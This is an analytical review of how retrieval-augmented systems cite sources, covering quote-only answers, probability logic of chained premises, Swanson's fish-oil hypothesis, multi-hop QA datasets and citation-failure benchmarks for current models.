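Worledge and colleagues also sorted the quoted answers that received less than the top utility rating by their faults. One fault was giving the premises without the conclusion. Of 153 quoted answers to multi-hop questions, 40 fell short of the top rating, and 21 of those (14% of all 153) lacked the conclusion. For Natural Questions, 4 of 131 quoted answers (3%) had this fault, and excessive length was more common.

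These two rates give a rough idea of what a particular service might lose. If one question in ten is multi-hop and the rest resemble ordinary web queries, about 4% of answers would lack a conclusion that readers wanted. If half are multi-hop, about 8% would. The loss would probably be larger if only quoted text were allowed, because the quoted answers in this experiment could include some unquoted words, and even a word such as "no" can state a conclusion.

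Refusals are a poor substitute for such counts because, like GopherCite's "I don't know", they can have causes unrelated to the rule. The systems built on quotations declined 44 of 300 questions that required a web search, but in 32 of the 44 the search had failed to find usable sources. They declined none of the 300 questions that came with sources.

All the answers in this study come from 2024 models, and current models might well cite better than Gemini did. The multi-hop result is less likely to become outdated because it follows from the definitions. A paraphrase that adds no conclusion will not contain one, no matter which model writes it.

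*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) examined a related trade-off without human raters. It compared ways of shortening retrieved passages before a small language model (7 billion parameters) answers from them, including selecting sentences and writing a summary. On the ambiguous questions of ASQA, citations to the summaries scored 0.86 for precision when a program checked claims against the summary, but 0.12 when it checked them against the original text. Sentence selection scored 0.49 against the original text, close to the 0.51 for unshortened passages, but the answers contained fewer of the expected facts (0.26 against 0.34).

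The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of summaries. The program traced a summary back to its sources by looking for a single original extract that entailed the summary text, so it missed support spread over several extracts. The summaries were also shorter than the selected sentences, at 8% of the original length compared with 26%. Mody did not check the automatic scores against human judgements.

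### SEMQA and the words between the quotations

To get fluent answers, a designer can let the model write the words that join the quotations. *SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) proposed a format in which every factual statement is a marked span from a numbered source and the model supplies only "non-factual" connecting text. Its dataset, QuoteSum, contains 4,009 answers to 1,376 questions. People wrote the answers with a tool that tracked everything they copied.

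In an answer about the song "I'll Be Home for Christmas", the writer copied the title, the name "Bing Crosby" and the year "1943" from a source, and supplied the words "was originally released by". Without these words, the reader would have only a title, a name and a date, not how they are related. In a user study, readers found answers in this format more comprehensive than ordinary cited answers and much easier to verify.

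But connecting words often add factual claims. "Was originally released by" specifies Crosby's connection to the song. For the bridge records, a system could write: "Dana Holt inspected Alder Bridge" before "Holt's inspector's licence expired". Both quotations are exact and would pass a string comparison, but the word the system supplied, "before", makes the sentence false. Schuster and colleagues do score the whole answer for overlap with human-written answers, but "before" in place of "after" would change only one word in ten.

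QuoteSum rarely tests this weakness. Its questions, such as who has played Wonder Woman, have several answers, and Schuster and colleagues looked for passages that each answered the question independently. This is the union pattern, in which the connecting words add little. They concede that some questions may not have an adequate answer in this format. Chains and comparisons are probably among them, because the connecting words would contain the conclusion.

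### Whether longer citations help

Another way to reduce the loss is to quote more text at a time, so that facts from neighbouring sentences are quoted together. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each model received a complete document divided into numbered chunks and cited chunk numbers as it answered. The text stayed the same while the chunk size varied from one sentence to 32. Another language model judged whether each cited chunk was relevant and whether the cited chunks together supported the statement.

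In one example, the model had to connect Alberic III with a relative. With one-sentence chunks, it answered correctly but cited only the sentence that named him, not the following sentences, which gave the relationship. With a larger chunk, the same citation covered the whole passage. Scores were generally best with chunks of four to eight sentences.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, attribution quality was about 14% to 73% lower with the finest chunks than with the best chunk size. They write that fine-grained citation "degrades attribution quality by 16–276%", but those percentages are the gains of the best chunk size over the finest, and a score cannot fall by more than 100%. The largest gain matches a rise from 0.129 to 0.485 on one set of questions, where the finest chunks had two sentences.

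Even so, the experiment is weaker evidence against short quotations than it appears. The precision score counts a whole chunk as relevant if any part of it is, so an irrelevant sentence lowers the score when the model cites it separately but not when it is part of a large chunk with relevant text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a model with precise command of the text would cite only the sentences it needed.

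A second problem is that the comparison matched statements by the total amount of text they cited, so one group treats a statement citing a single eight-sentence chunk as equivalent to one citing about ten separate sentences. A statement that needs ten separate sentences may be a harder claim. The 70-billion-parameter model gained least (0.506 to 0.588) in the group closest to ordinary citation, with two or three sentences per statement, and the margins of error overlap widely.

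In the experiment, the citation unit had little effect on whether answers were correct. Accuracy changed by between −2.3% and +4.4% when each model moved from single sentences to its best chunk size for citations. Long citations also help only when the facts are close together, so they don't help if R1 and R2 are in different documents.

### Quoting the premises and leaving the conclusion to the reader

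Defenders of strict quotation can reply that nothing is lost as long as the system shows the right passages, because readers can draw the conclusion themselves. VerbatimRAG, the open-source framework on which ACL-Verbatim runs, works this way. An extractor, either a large language model or a much smaller model trained for the task, marks the parts of the retrieved chunks that bear on the question, and the user sees only those parts.

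The ratings give the reply some support. Of the 153 quoted answers to multi-hop questions, 113 received the top score for utility. Many of these questions ask for a name, such as that of a prince's paternal grandfather. If one quotation names the prince's father and another names that man's father, the reader can see the answer. Worledge and colleagues also recommend quotation for lawyers searching case materials, since lawyers construct the argument themselves.

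But the reader can draw the conclusion only if the system shows every premise. Recski and colleagues tested several extractors for ACL-Verbatim. The best was a model of only 150 million parameters that labels each word as evidence or not, and it learned from labels produced by a larger language model. Its word-level F1, which combines precision and recall, was 53.6, against 48.7 for the best large language model, GLM-5. It was good at leaving out irrelevant text. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 test chunks, and human annotators had found nothing relevant in 53.

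Joint support depends more on how many of the passages marked by annotators the extractor showed in full, which was 35.9%. If an answer needs two of these passages and the extractor finds each independently, it will show both only 13% of the time. Another model, Nemotron, was instructed to select broadly and showed 59.0% of the passages in full, which would give 35% for a pair, but about 70% of the words it selected were irrelevant. These figures are rough because the test had only 20 questions, all machine-written, and the researchers did the annotation themselves. They still suggest that dropping the conclusion does not make the system's task easy.

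The quoted reply also leaves the reader with work that Worledge and colleagues did not time, such as inferring the answer "no" from four quotations. For a medical question about how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer was nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger, and the reader had to assemble a schedule from them.

Finally, a selection of quotations can suggest a conclusion that nobody has checked. A resident who asks whether Holt was licensed on the day of the inspection and receives R1 and R2 together will probably conclude that Holt was not, overlooking a possible renewal. If the system had written that conclusion down, a human or automatic judge could have compared it with the records and caught the oversight.

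## How securely a conclusion follows from its sources

The text doesn't state that Holt was unlicensed or give the total repair cost, but a reader can infer both. Concluding from R1 and R2 that Holt was unlicensed requires an assumption about how licences usually work, so the conclusion could be false even if every record is accurate. The total only requires adding up the costs in R3, so it must be correct if the record is accurate.

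Premises can support a conclusion in four ways that matter here.

| Relation | Premises | Conclusion | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Repairs cost 40,000 euros in 2023 and 70,000 euros in 2024 | Repairs cost more in 2024 than in 2023 | Only an error in the amounts |
| Default | Holt's licence expired on 31 January | Holt had no licence in March | A record of a renewal in February |
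| Induction | Engineers found cracks in Alder Bridge and Birch Bridge | The town's other bridges have cracks too | An inspection that finds a sound bridge |
| Conjecture | Engineers found cracks in Alder Bridge and Birch Bridge | The builders used poor concrete for both | A test that finds good concrete |

In a deduction, the premises entail the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* contrasts this with inferring from 1,000 white swans that all swans are white, where the premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it. The swan argument is an induction because it extends a pattern from examined cases to others.

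A default assumes that a particular case follows the normal pattern, and it holds until someone learns that the case is an exception. A conjecture goes furthest beyond the text, because it introduces something the premises do not mention, here the concrete, to explain them. Other explanations are usually possible. Frost or heavy lorries, for example, could also have cracked both bridges.

### What the two records entail about Holt

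R1 gives the inspector's full name, but R2 gives only a surname. Taken strictly, the two records entail that someone named Dana Holt inspected Alder Bridge on 3 March 2025, and that the inspector's licence of someone named Holt had expired 31 days earlier. To conclude that the inspector was unlicensed, a reader needs two bridging premises:

1. Both records refer to the same Holt.
2. Holt did not renew the licence between its expiry and the inspection.

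With both premises added, the conclusion follows by deduction, provided that Holt held no other licence.

Writing out the premises turns a default inference into a deduction. This doesn't make the conclusion more certain, but it shows which premises are in doubt so that someone can check them. A register that lists only one inspector named Holt would nearly settle the first premise. The second relies on the records not mentioning a renewal, which is weak evidence unless the town would normally file renewals there.

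### How doubt adds up

The argument about Holt now has four premises (the two records and the two assumptions), and each is open to some doubt. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, studied how much of that doubt reaches the conclusion. They define the uncertainty of a proposition, *u*, as the probability that it is false. The basic theorem, associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, is that a validly deduced conclusion is at most as uncertain as its premises added together:

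*u*(conclusion) ≤ *u*(premise 1) + *u*(premise 2) + … + *u*(premise *n*)

In a valid deduction, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false, so the probability that the conclusion is false cannot exceed that sum either.

Suppose an argument has five premises, each with a probability of 0.95. Their uncertainties add up to 0.25, so the probability that all five are true is at least 0.75. It is exactly 0.75 if no two premises can be false together, about 0.774 (0.95⁵) if the premises are independent, and 0.95 if they are always either all true or all false. The conclusion is at least as probable as all five premises being true, and it may be more probable, since a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it fails. For example, Holt might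 have been unlicensed because the authorities had suspended the licence.

If two premises each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that both are true is between 0.90 and 0.95. With five such premises, the probability that all are true is between 0.75 and 0.95. Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* studies how extra premises make conclusions less precise in several other forms of argument.

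In a second theorem, Adams and Levine show that if a deduction needs all its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Once that sum reaches 1, the conclusion may have no chance of being true. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, this takes 20 premises. They consider arguments from two, three or four premises unlikely to lead to highly improbable conclusions, although the total uncertainty may still be unacceptable.

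The doubts a system must add up depend on what it asserts. If it says "According to these records, Holt was unlicensed," it takes R1 and R2 as given and adds only the doubts about the bridging premises. If there is a 98% chance that the records refer to the same Holt and an 85% chance that there was no renewal, those doubts total 17%, so the conclusion is at least 83% probable. A system that drops "according to these records" must also allow for the chance that a clerk entered a wrong date.

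Some conclusions can hold even when some of their premises are wrong. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say that they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the answers but depends on every one of them. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties add up to 10 and the theorem guarantees nothing. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it is false only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. The expected number of wrong answers among the 629 is about six, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or 21%, however the errors are related, and it is close to zero if they are independent.

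Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, which logic alone cannot supply. Independence also determines how much a source adds when it repeats another. Suppose there is only one Holt, and R1, R2 and R6 (the register entry that repeats the expiry date) each have a 5% chance of being wrong. With R1 and R2 alone, there is at most a 10% uncertainty that the licence had expired before the inspection. If R6's errors are independent of the others, adding it lowers that limit to about 5%. But if a clerk copied R2 from the register, both dates will be wrong together and the limit stays at 10%.

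### The preface paradox

Doubt also accumulates across the sentences of a long answer, even when none of them is a premise for another. Makinson (1965) illustrated the problem in *The Paradox of the Preface* with the example of an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also has good reason to believe that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems rational.

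If a book contains 300 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%. The paradox arises if an author who accepts each statement must also accept that they are all true.

Makinson tentatively answered that each belief can be rational while the set of them is not. He acknowledged the awkward consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set. Since the author does not know where the mistakes are, it is hard to see which beliefs to change.

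Philosophers still disagree about the underlying rule that someone justified in believing A and justified in believing B is also justified in believing "A and B". Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, recounts Henry Kyburg's case against it, made a few years before the preface paradox. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If that is high enough to accept that a given ticket will lose, it is also high enough for every other ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Kyburg thought the rule needed limits and called the insistence on applying it everywhere "conjunctivitis". Accepting only what is certain would avoid the problem, but Kyburg replied that this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

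*The Review Paradox* (2013) defends the rule by arguing that giving it up causes further trouble when beliefs change over time. For example, suppose someone accepts any statement that is at least 90% probable, and A and B are independent and each 93% probable. This person accepts A and accepts B, but not "A and B", which is only 86% probable. If they then learn for certain that A is true, "A and B" becomes 93% probable, so they come to accept it even though they have only confirmed something they already believed.

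In his later paper, Makinson proposes keeping the rule as a "lossy" one, which people may use if they calculate how much certainty they could lose. He criticises a cruder practice that has appealed to some computer scientists, in which a program treats every accepted conclusion as certain until something overturns it. A system that answers from documents would do the same if it checked each sentence separately and then freely used the approved sentences as premises for new ones. The lossy rule suits such a system better because it allows conclusions from two or three well-supported statements but discourages long chains of them.

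### Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, published a hypothesis about Raynaud's syndrome that he had assembled from other people's articles. In this syndrome, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers narrow so much that blood stops flowing.

Some articles reported that the blood of Raynaud's patients was unusually viscous and that their red blood cells were less flexible than normal. Others reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Swanson's argument drew on 34 articles about how such changes in the blood might help Raynaud's patients and 25 about fish oil's effects on blood. The two groups did not cite each other, and nobody had published the conclusion they jointly suggested, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. According to *Conceptual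 biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Swanson called the literatures "complementary but disjoint" and the connection between them "undiscovered public knowledge".

According to *EpiphaNet*, which presents a tool for making similar discoveries, Swanson began with articles on Raynaud's, noticed the reports about blood, and then looked for articles on those blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. These led him to fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* denies that he used such an open-ended search, but the strength of the argument does not depend on how he found it.

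The articles did not entail that fish oil helps patients. That conclusion needs several bridging premises:

- The abnormal blood contributes to the attacks and does not merely accompany them.
- Fish oil changes the blood of Raynaud's patients as it changes other people's.
- The change is large enough to matter.
- No other effect of fish oil cancels the benefit.

Even if each of these were 75% probable, their uncertainties would add up to 1, so Adams's theorem would not guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero. The articles did support a conjecture that fish oil might help, which was enough to justify a trial. A quote-only system could not have offered that conjecture in 1986, because no article stated it.

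Shared links of this kind are common. *Extending the mutual information measure* ranked items in the medical literature by the number of links connecting them to Raynaud's, and fish oil came 1,025th. It fell to 1,512th when the ranking used a statistical measure of link strength. The list included connections already known to researchers, but it still shows that a link through a third subject is weak evidence by itself.

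The clinical evidence came later, in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). DiGiacomo and colleagues randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, then cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long an attack took to begin. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. They concluded that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies a disease such as scleroderma.

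The numbers behind that conclusion are small. Among patients with primary Raynaud's who had an attack in the first test, five of eleven on fish oil had none at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. DiGiacomo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for this difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about 0.16 for the same counts, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. These attacks were responses to cold water in a laboratory, and fewer of them there does not necessarily mean fewer in daily life.

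After an early report of these results, Swanson wrote in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) that they supported his main point, that separate literatures are potential sources of new knowledge. The word "potential" makes this claim reasonable, but the trial is much weaker evidence that fish oil is an effective treatment.

Later reviews did not strengthen the case for treatment. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) combined trials by type of therapy, including three of essential fatty acids, a group that includes those in fish oil, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. *Complementary therapies for patients with systemic sclerosis* (Showalter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) describes two other small trials with conflicting results. In one,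 21 patients took evening primrose oil or a placebo, and those on the oil had fewer and shorter attacks. In the other, 25 patients took a different fatty-acid supplement or a placebo for six months, and both groups responded the same to cold. Neither trial used fish oil, so they test Swanson's hypothesis only indirectly. *Nutritional Strategies to Increase Nitric Oxide Signaling in Raynaud's Phenomenon* concludes that no complementary therapy for the condition has proven effective.

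The case has become a standard test for discovery software. For example, *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* tests whether a program given only material from before 1986 can connect Raynaud's with fish oil. Passing the test shows that a program can rediscover Swanson's conjecture, but it adds no evidence about patients.

Since 1989, a quote-only system could have answered the question directly by copying the trial's conclusion that fish oil "improves tolerance to cold exposure" in primary Raynaud's. The quotation would be exact but would sound more certain than a trial of 32 people can justify.

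## Connecting facts across documents

Swanson combined dozens of articles and arrived at a conjecture. Most questions that span documents have a definite answer and need only two to four stated facts. Researchers usually test systems on these multi-hop questions. According to *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023), the number of hops is the number of texts needed, not the number of inference steps. Adding the three repair costs in R3 is therefore a single-hop task, while comparing the dates in R1 and R2 takes two hops.

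### Bridge questions and comparison questions

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) centers on two kinds of question. A bridge question describes something without naming it, so the reader must identify it before looking up the answer. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first learn that he is Thom Yorke. A comparison question names two things and asks about a property they share, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams.

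One HotpotQA question asks for the former band of a member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album *Apple* came out. Finding the answer, Malfunkshun, requires two Wikipedia paragraphs, one about Mother Love Bone and one about Malfunkshun's album *Return to Olympus*.

| Step | In this example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first fact | Andrew Wood of Mother Love Bone died days before the scheduled release | The system picks another member of the band |
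| Resolve the shared entity | The other paragraph mentions an Andrew Wood "later of Mother Love Bone" | Two people have the same name |
| Find the second fact | Wood was Malfunkshun's lead singer | The search misses this paragraph, because the question mentions neither Wood nor Malfunkshun |
| Check dates and definitions | "Later" places Malfunkshun before Mother Love Bone | *Return to Olympus* came out after Wood's death, so its release date could suggest the opposite order |
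| Conclude | His former band was Malfunkshun | The system stops early and answers "Andrew Wood" |

An error at any step carries through to the answer, even if every quotation is exact. In this example, the words "later of Mother Love Bone" confirm that both paragraphs describe the same man. Connecting the records about Holt required a bridging premise that they described the same person.

To answer a comparison question, the reader finds one fact about each thing and checks that both describe the same property. Another HotpotQA question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The recorded answer is "yes", since each paragraph lists three people. But the three people listed for Guster are its *founding* members, and a band can add members later, so the quoted words don't show how many members Guster had.

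The facts are usually easier to find for comparison questions because these name both things being compared. Yang and colleagues tested a model both when it was given ten paragraphs that included the two it needed and when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Its F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions. That model is long obsolete, but a search based on the words of a bridge question still has to find a passage that may contain few of them.

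### How three datasets record the evidence

HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions. Paid workers wrote each one from a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs and marked the sentences needed to answer it. These "supporting facts" let a program score the evidence as well as the answer. Yang and colleagues also defined a joint score:

*P*(joint) = *P*(answer) × *P*(evidence), *R*(joint) = *R*(answer) × *R*(evidence)

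Here *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and joint F1 is the harmonic mean of the two products. If a system gives the exact answer but cites only one of two necessary sentences, joint precision is 1, joint recall is 1/2 and joint F1 is 2/3. A wrong answer that shares no words with the reference scores 0, however good its citations are.

In the ten-paragraph setting, the 2018 model gave exactly the right answer to 45% of questions, but it matched both the answer and the recorded sentences exactly for only 12%. Human workers matched both for 52%. They disagreed more about the evidence than about the answers, so requiring an exact match with one person's list of sentences is probably too strict.

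A list of sentences also leaves out how the facts connect. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which adds a reasoning path. The dataset combines Wikipedia text with Wikidata, a database of facts, and its questions were generated with templates and logical rules. *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (2021) reports 192,606 questions of four types, with separate scores for the answer, the supporting facts and the path. One type, bridge-comparison, combines both patterns, as in the question about the two film directors. The evidence can span up to four paragraphs, as *Locate Then Ask* (2022) notes, whereas HotpotQA's is always in two.

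*MuSiQue* (2021) describes a third dataset, which records each question's sub-questions, their answers and the supporting paragraphs. A sub-question can refer to an earlier answer with a placeholder such as "#1". The chain about the official languages of Mohammad Najibullah's country shows how the three formats differ.

| Dataset | How it would record the chain |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | The sentence about his presidency and the sentence about Afghanistan's languages |
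| 2WikiMultiHopQA | The same sentences, plus the path (Najibullah, president of, Afghanistan) → (Afghanistan, official languages, Pashto and Dari) |
| MuSiQue | "Which country was Najibullah president of?" Afghanistan. "What are the official languages of #1?" Pashto and Dari. A paragraph for each |

### Multi-hop questions that one passage can answer

A correct answer to one of these questions does not prove that the system connected facts. Min, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) with a model that could not combine paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies with a question separately, proposed an answer from each, and kept the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain it. The model reached an F1 of 67, while the best published system they listed had about 70.

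One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call the bonobo the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can pick out the answer without knowing anything about the reserve.

Min and colleagues then tested people on 200 bridge questions. With all ten paragraphs, people scored 87 F1. When the researchers withheld the paragraph needed for the other half of the chain, a different group scored 82. The researchers also sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needed to answer them:

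| What the reader needed | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the others offered no plausible alternative | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question was redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question was never multi-hop | 8% |
| Unclear, because the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

Yang and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of the questions could be answered from one paragraph. Much of the gap between their estimate and Min and colleagues' arises because Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning that would lead from the two intended paragraphs to the answer, while Min and colleagues also counted answers that a reader could reach by eliminating the other paragraphs.

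Elimination and redundancy have different consequences for a system that has to support its answers. A question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures also describes him as an industrialist and a pioneer of shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so a passage naming him is enough to identify him. The bonobo paragraph, however, contains the right answer but doesn't mention the reserve, so a system that cited it alone would give the right answer without supporting it.

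Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. Min and colleagues classed 45% of them as multi-hop and another 36% as possibly multi-hop, and the single-paragraph model did little better than chance on both groups. Only 17% were clearly answerable from one paragraph. Yang and colleagues had anticipated the problem for some comparison questions. A reader can tell whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK from the Iron Maiden article alone, so Yang and colleagues preferred to ask whether the two bands come from the same country.

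Replacing the irrelevant paragraphs with more misleading ones helped only somewhat. It lowered the single-paragraph model's F1 from 67 to 47, but training the model on paragraphs chosen in the same way brought its F1 back to 60.

MuSiQue instead controlled how the questions were put together. It drew on a large pool of single-hop questions and joined two when the answer to one appeared in the other. "Which country was Najibullah president of?" has the answer Afghanistan, which appears in "What are the official languages of Afghanistan?", so the two can become a question about the languages of Najibullah's country. Repeating this gave chains of up to four questions. Joining questions is not enough, since the bonobo question has the same structure, so MuSiQue kept only the combinations judged to require connected reasoning, where each step depends on the answer to the one before. *Compositional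 Self-Improvement* (2026) counts 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions in the part of MuSiQue used for evaluation.

This selection doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 the MuSiQue questions without documents, and it still reached an F1 of 36, compared with 76 when it had them. A right answer from a current model is therefore even weaker evidence that it used the passages.

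### Right answers with incomplete citations

Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish two ways a cited answer can fail. In their example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004.

- If the system answers "1960", no combination of the documents supports it. This is a **response failure**, and better citations could not repair it.
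- If it answers "28 March 2004" but cites documents 3 and 4, the answer is right and part of the evidence is missing. This is a **citation failure**.
- If it gives that date and cites documents 2 and 4, it succeeds.

A reader who knows that Kinshasa is the capital may not need document 2. If the facts were less familiar, the reader could not tell without it that the passage about the coup answers the question.

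Earlier tests mixed these failures together, and most relied on automatic judges, which often make mistakes on chains. Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark, CiteControl, from four datasets in which both the answer and the necessary documents are known. Each question comes with about 20 documents. In RepliQA, the answer appears word for word in one of them. In BoolQ-M, one document is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about invented people or things. MuSiQue's questions are chains. NeoQA's questions are about synthetic news articles, and some are chains while others are about the time between two events. Buchmann and Gurevych classify the time-span questions as "intersection", meaning that several facts combine into a new one. Their definition is broader than that of CAQA's category of the same name.

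The main measure is the share of necessary documents that a model cites when its answer is correct. If a question needs n documents, the program counts only the first n + 1 citations, so a model cannot score well by citing everything. The table gives this measure for five of the 18 models.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
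| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

When one document was enough to answer a question, all but the smallest models cited it almost every time. Every model did worse when a question required several documents. The real differences between models may be larger than the measured ones, because each score covers only the questions that the model answered correctly, and for weaker models those are probably the easier ones.

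Most of the missing citations were for the early documents in a chain, which led to the one containing the answer. Models usually cited the document with the answer, such as the report of the coup. They also reliably cited the documents in BoolQ-M, which rarely contain the word "yes" or "no", so the omissions cannot be explained only by the absence of the answer's words. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that the presence of a document containing the answer makes models less likely to cite the others. In NeoQA's time-span questions, neither document states the answer, and most models cited the evidence for these questions more completely than the evidence for the chains.

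GPT-5.2's errors on MuSiQue were mainly missing citations. When its citations were incomplete, it was one short on average, and about 89% of the citations it gave were correct. The instructions told it to cite every paragraph needed to verify the answer, but also to answer in a single phrase without explanation. That format may have caused some of the omissions, because a system that writes "Kinshasa is the capital" as a separate statement has an obvious place for the citation.

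### A proposed remedy and its limits

Buchmann and Gurevych's method, Citention, chooses citations by combining three kinds of score for each document. The first is the probability that the model assigns to citing it. The second comes from the model's attention values, internal numbers that govern how much each word of the answer draws on each part of the input. The third comes from ordinary search software, which compares the document with the question and the answer. The method learns from examples how to weight the scores, then cites the highest-scoring documents.

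On MuSiQue, the share of necessary documents cited rose from 54.3% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.1% to 85.4% for Qwen3-32B. Search software helped most with the early links, because the question often shares words with those documents even when the answer does not. For Qwen3-32B, combining the model's own citations with search scores, without attention, gave 84.6%, so attention added only 0.8 percentage points.

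The test favored the method, however, because Citention always cited one document more than the number known to be necessary, and a real system would not know that number. On their own, the models usually cited fewer documents than this limit, so part of the improvement may come from citing more documents, and the measure does not penalize the extra one. The results are more reassuring on two other datasets, where the method always cited two passages and citations improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The full method also needs attention values, which companies do not provide for closed models such as GPT-5.2.

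### Research agents on the open web

In all these tests except the Wikipedia searches, the necessary documents were already in the prompt. Research agents, which search the web over many steps and write up what they find, have to find the documents first. In *From Intent to Evidence*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on a benchmark of 296 questions in Chinese and English, first released in March 2026. They included models without search, models with search, and commercial research agents. GPT-5 first marked each answer right or wrong, and experts then reviewed the marks.

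One part of the benchmark tests evidence chains. A typical question quotes a sentence about file permissions from an unnamed document and asks how many contributions the document's publisher made on the code-sharing site GitHub on 1 March 2025. The agent has to find the sentence in a course for beginners, identify who published it, open that person's GitHub record for that day, and count four code changes and two proposed changes. The best system on these chains, Perplexity Deep Research, answered only 10.8% of the questions correctly.

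Another part requires the agent to connect information from several sources. In one task, it must use a unique identifier to profile an obscure person who shares a name with someone famous, which tests whether it can tell which sources are about the same person. No system got more than 8.3% of these right, probably one question in twelve. In another task, the agent must combine figures from separate financial reports, and the best score was 11.1%.

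Liu and colleagues report that Perplexity Deep Research scored 32.7% overall on the intersection questions. This must be an error, because in their detailed results it scored no more than 8.3% on any of the five intersection tasks. The figure matches the system's results on the questions about false premises, so someone probably put it in the wrong column. Recalculating from the detailed results, with the number of questions in each task inferred from the percentages, gives OpenAI Deep Research the best intersection score, about 7%. The best overall score, 19.9% for Grok Deep Research, is also doubtful, because it includes a category average higher than any of Grok's task scores in that category.

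Liu and colleagues deliberately chose obscure facts and misleading names, so even with these corrections, the low scores do not mean that agents fail at nine out of ten ordinary research questions. Some intersection tasks also require the agent to notice a rule that is not in the question, such as a legal limit on a financial trade, which is a different skill from combining two known facts.

They also built their own agents, which save every search query and result in a file so that later steps can return to earlier evidence. When they added tools to check which claims the sources share and track where each came from, the overall score rose from 10.5% to 13.3% with GPT-5 and from 10.8% to 11.8% with Grok-4.1-fast. These gains are small, and the comparison does not show how much the saved searches contributed, because both versions had them.

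### Whether finding or citing is harder

Buchmann and Gurevych's counts make it possible to divide GPT-5.2's results into three outcomes.

| Dataset | Wrong answer | Right answer, incomplete citations | Right answer, complete citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| BoolQ-M | 9% | 0% | 91% |
| MuSiQue | 31% | 21% | 48% |
| NeoQA | 4% | 12% | 84% |

On MuSiQue, wrong answers were more common than incomplete citations, but the grading program compared each answer's wording with a reference answer, so it could reject a correct answer that was worded differently. This may also explain why GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on 17% of RepliQA questions, even though their answers are in the text. Citation was the larger problem on NeoQA, where answering was easier because each question came with six possible answers.

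When the prompt already contains the necessary documents, citing every step is therefore about as hard as reaching the answer. Nearly a third of GPT-5.2's correct answers on MuSiQue lacked a citation that a reader would need. On the open web, finding the answer is still the main obstacle, at least for early 2026 systems on questions designed to be hard to search. Newer models may do much better at both, but a test that marks only the final answer will not show whether their citations have improved.

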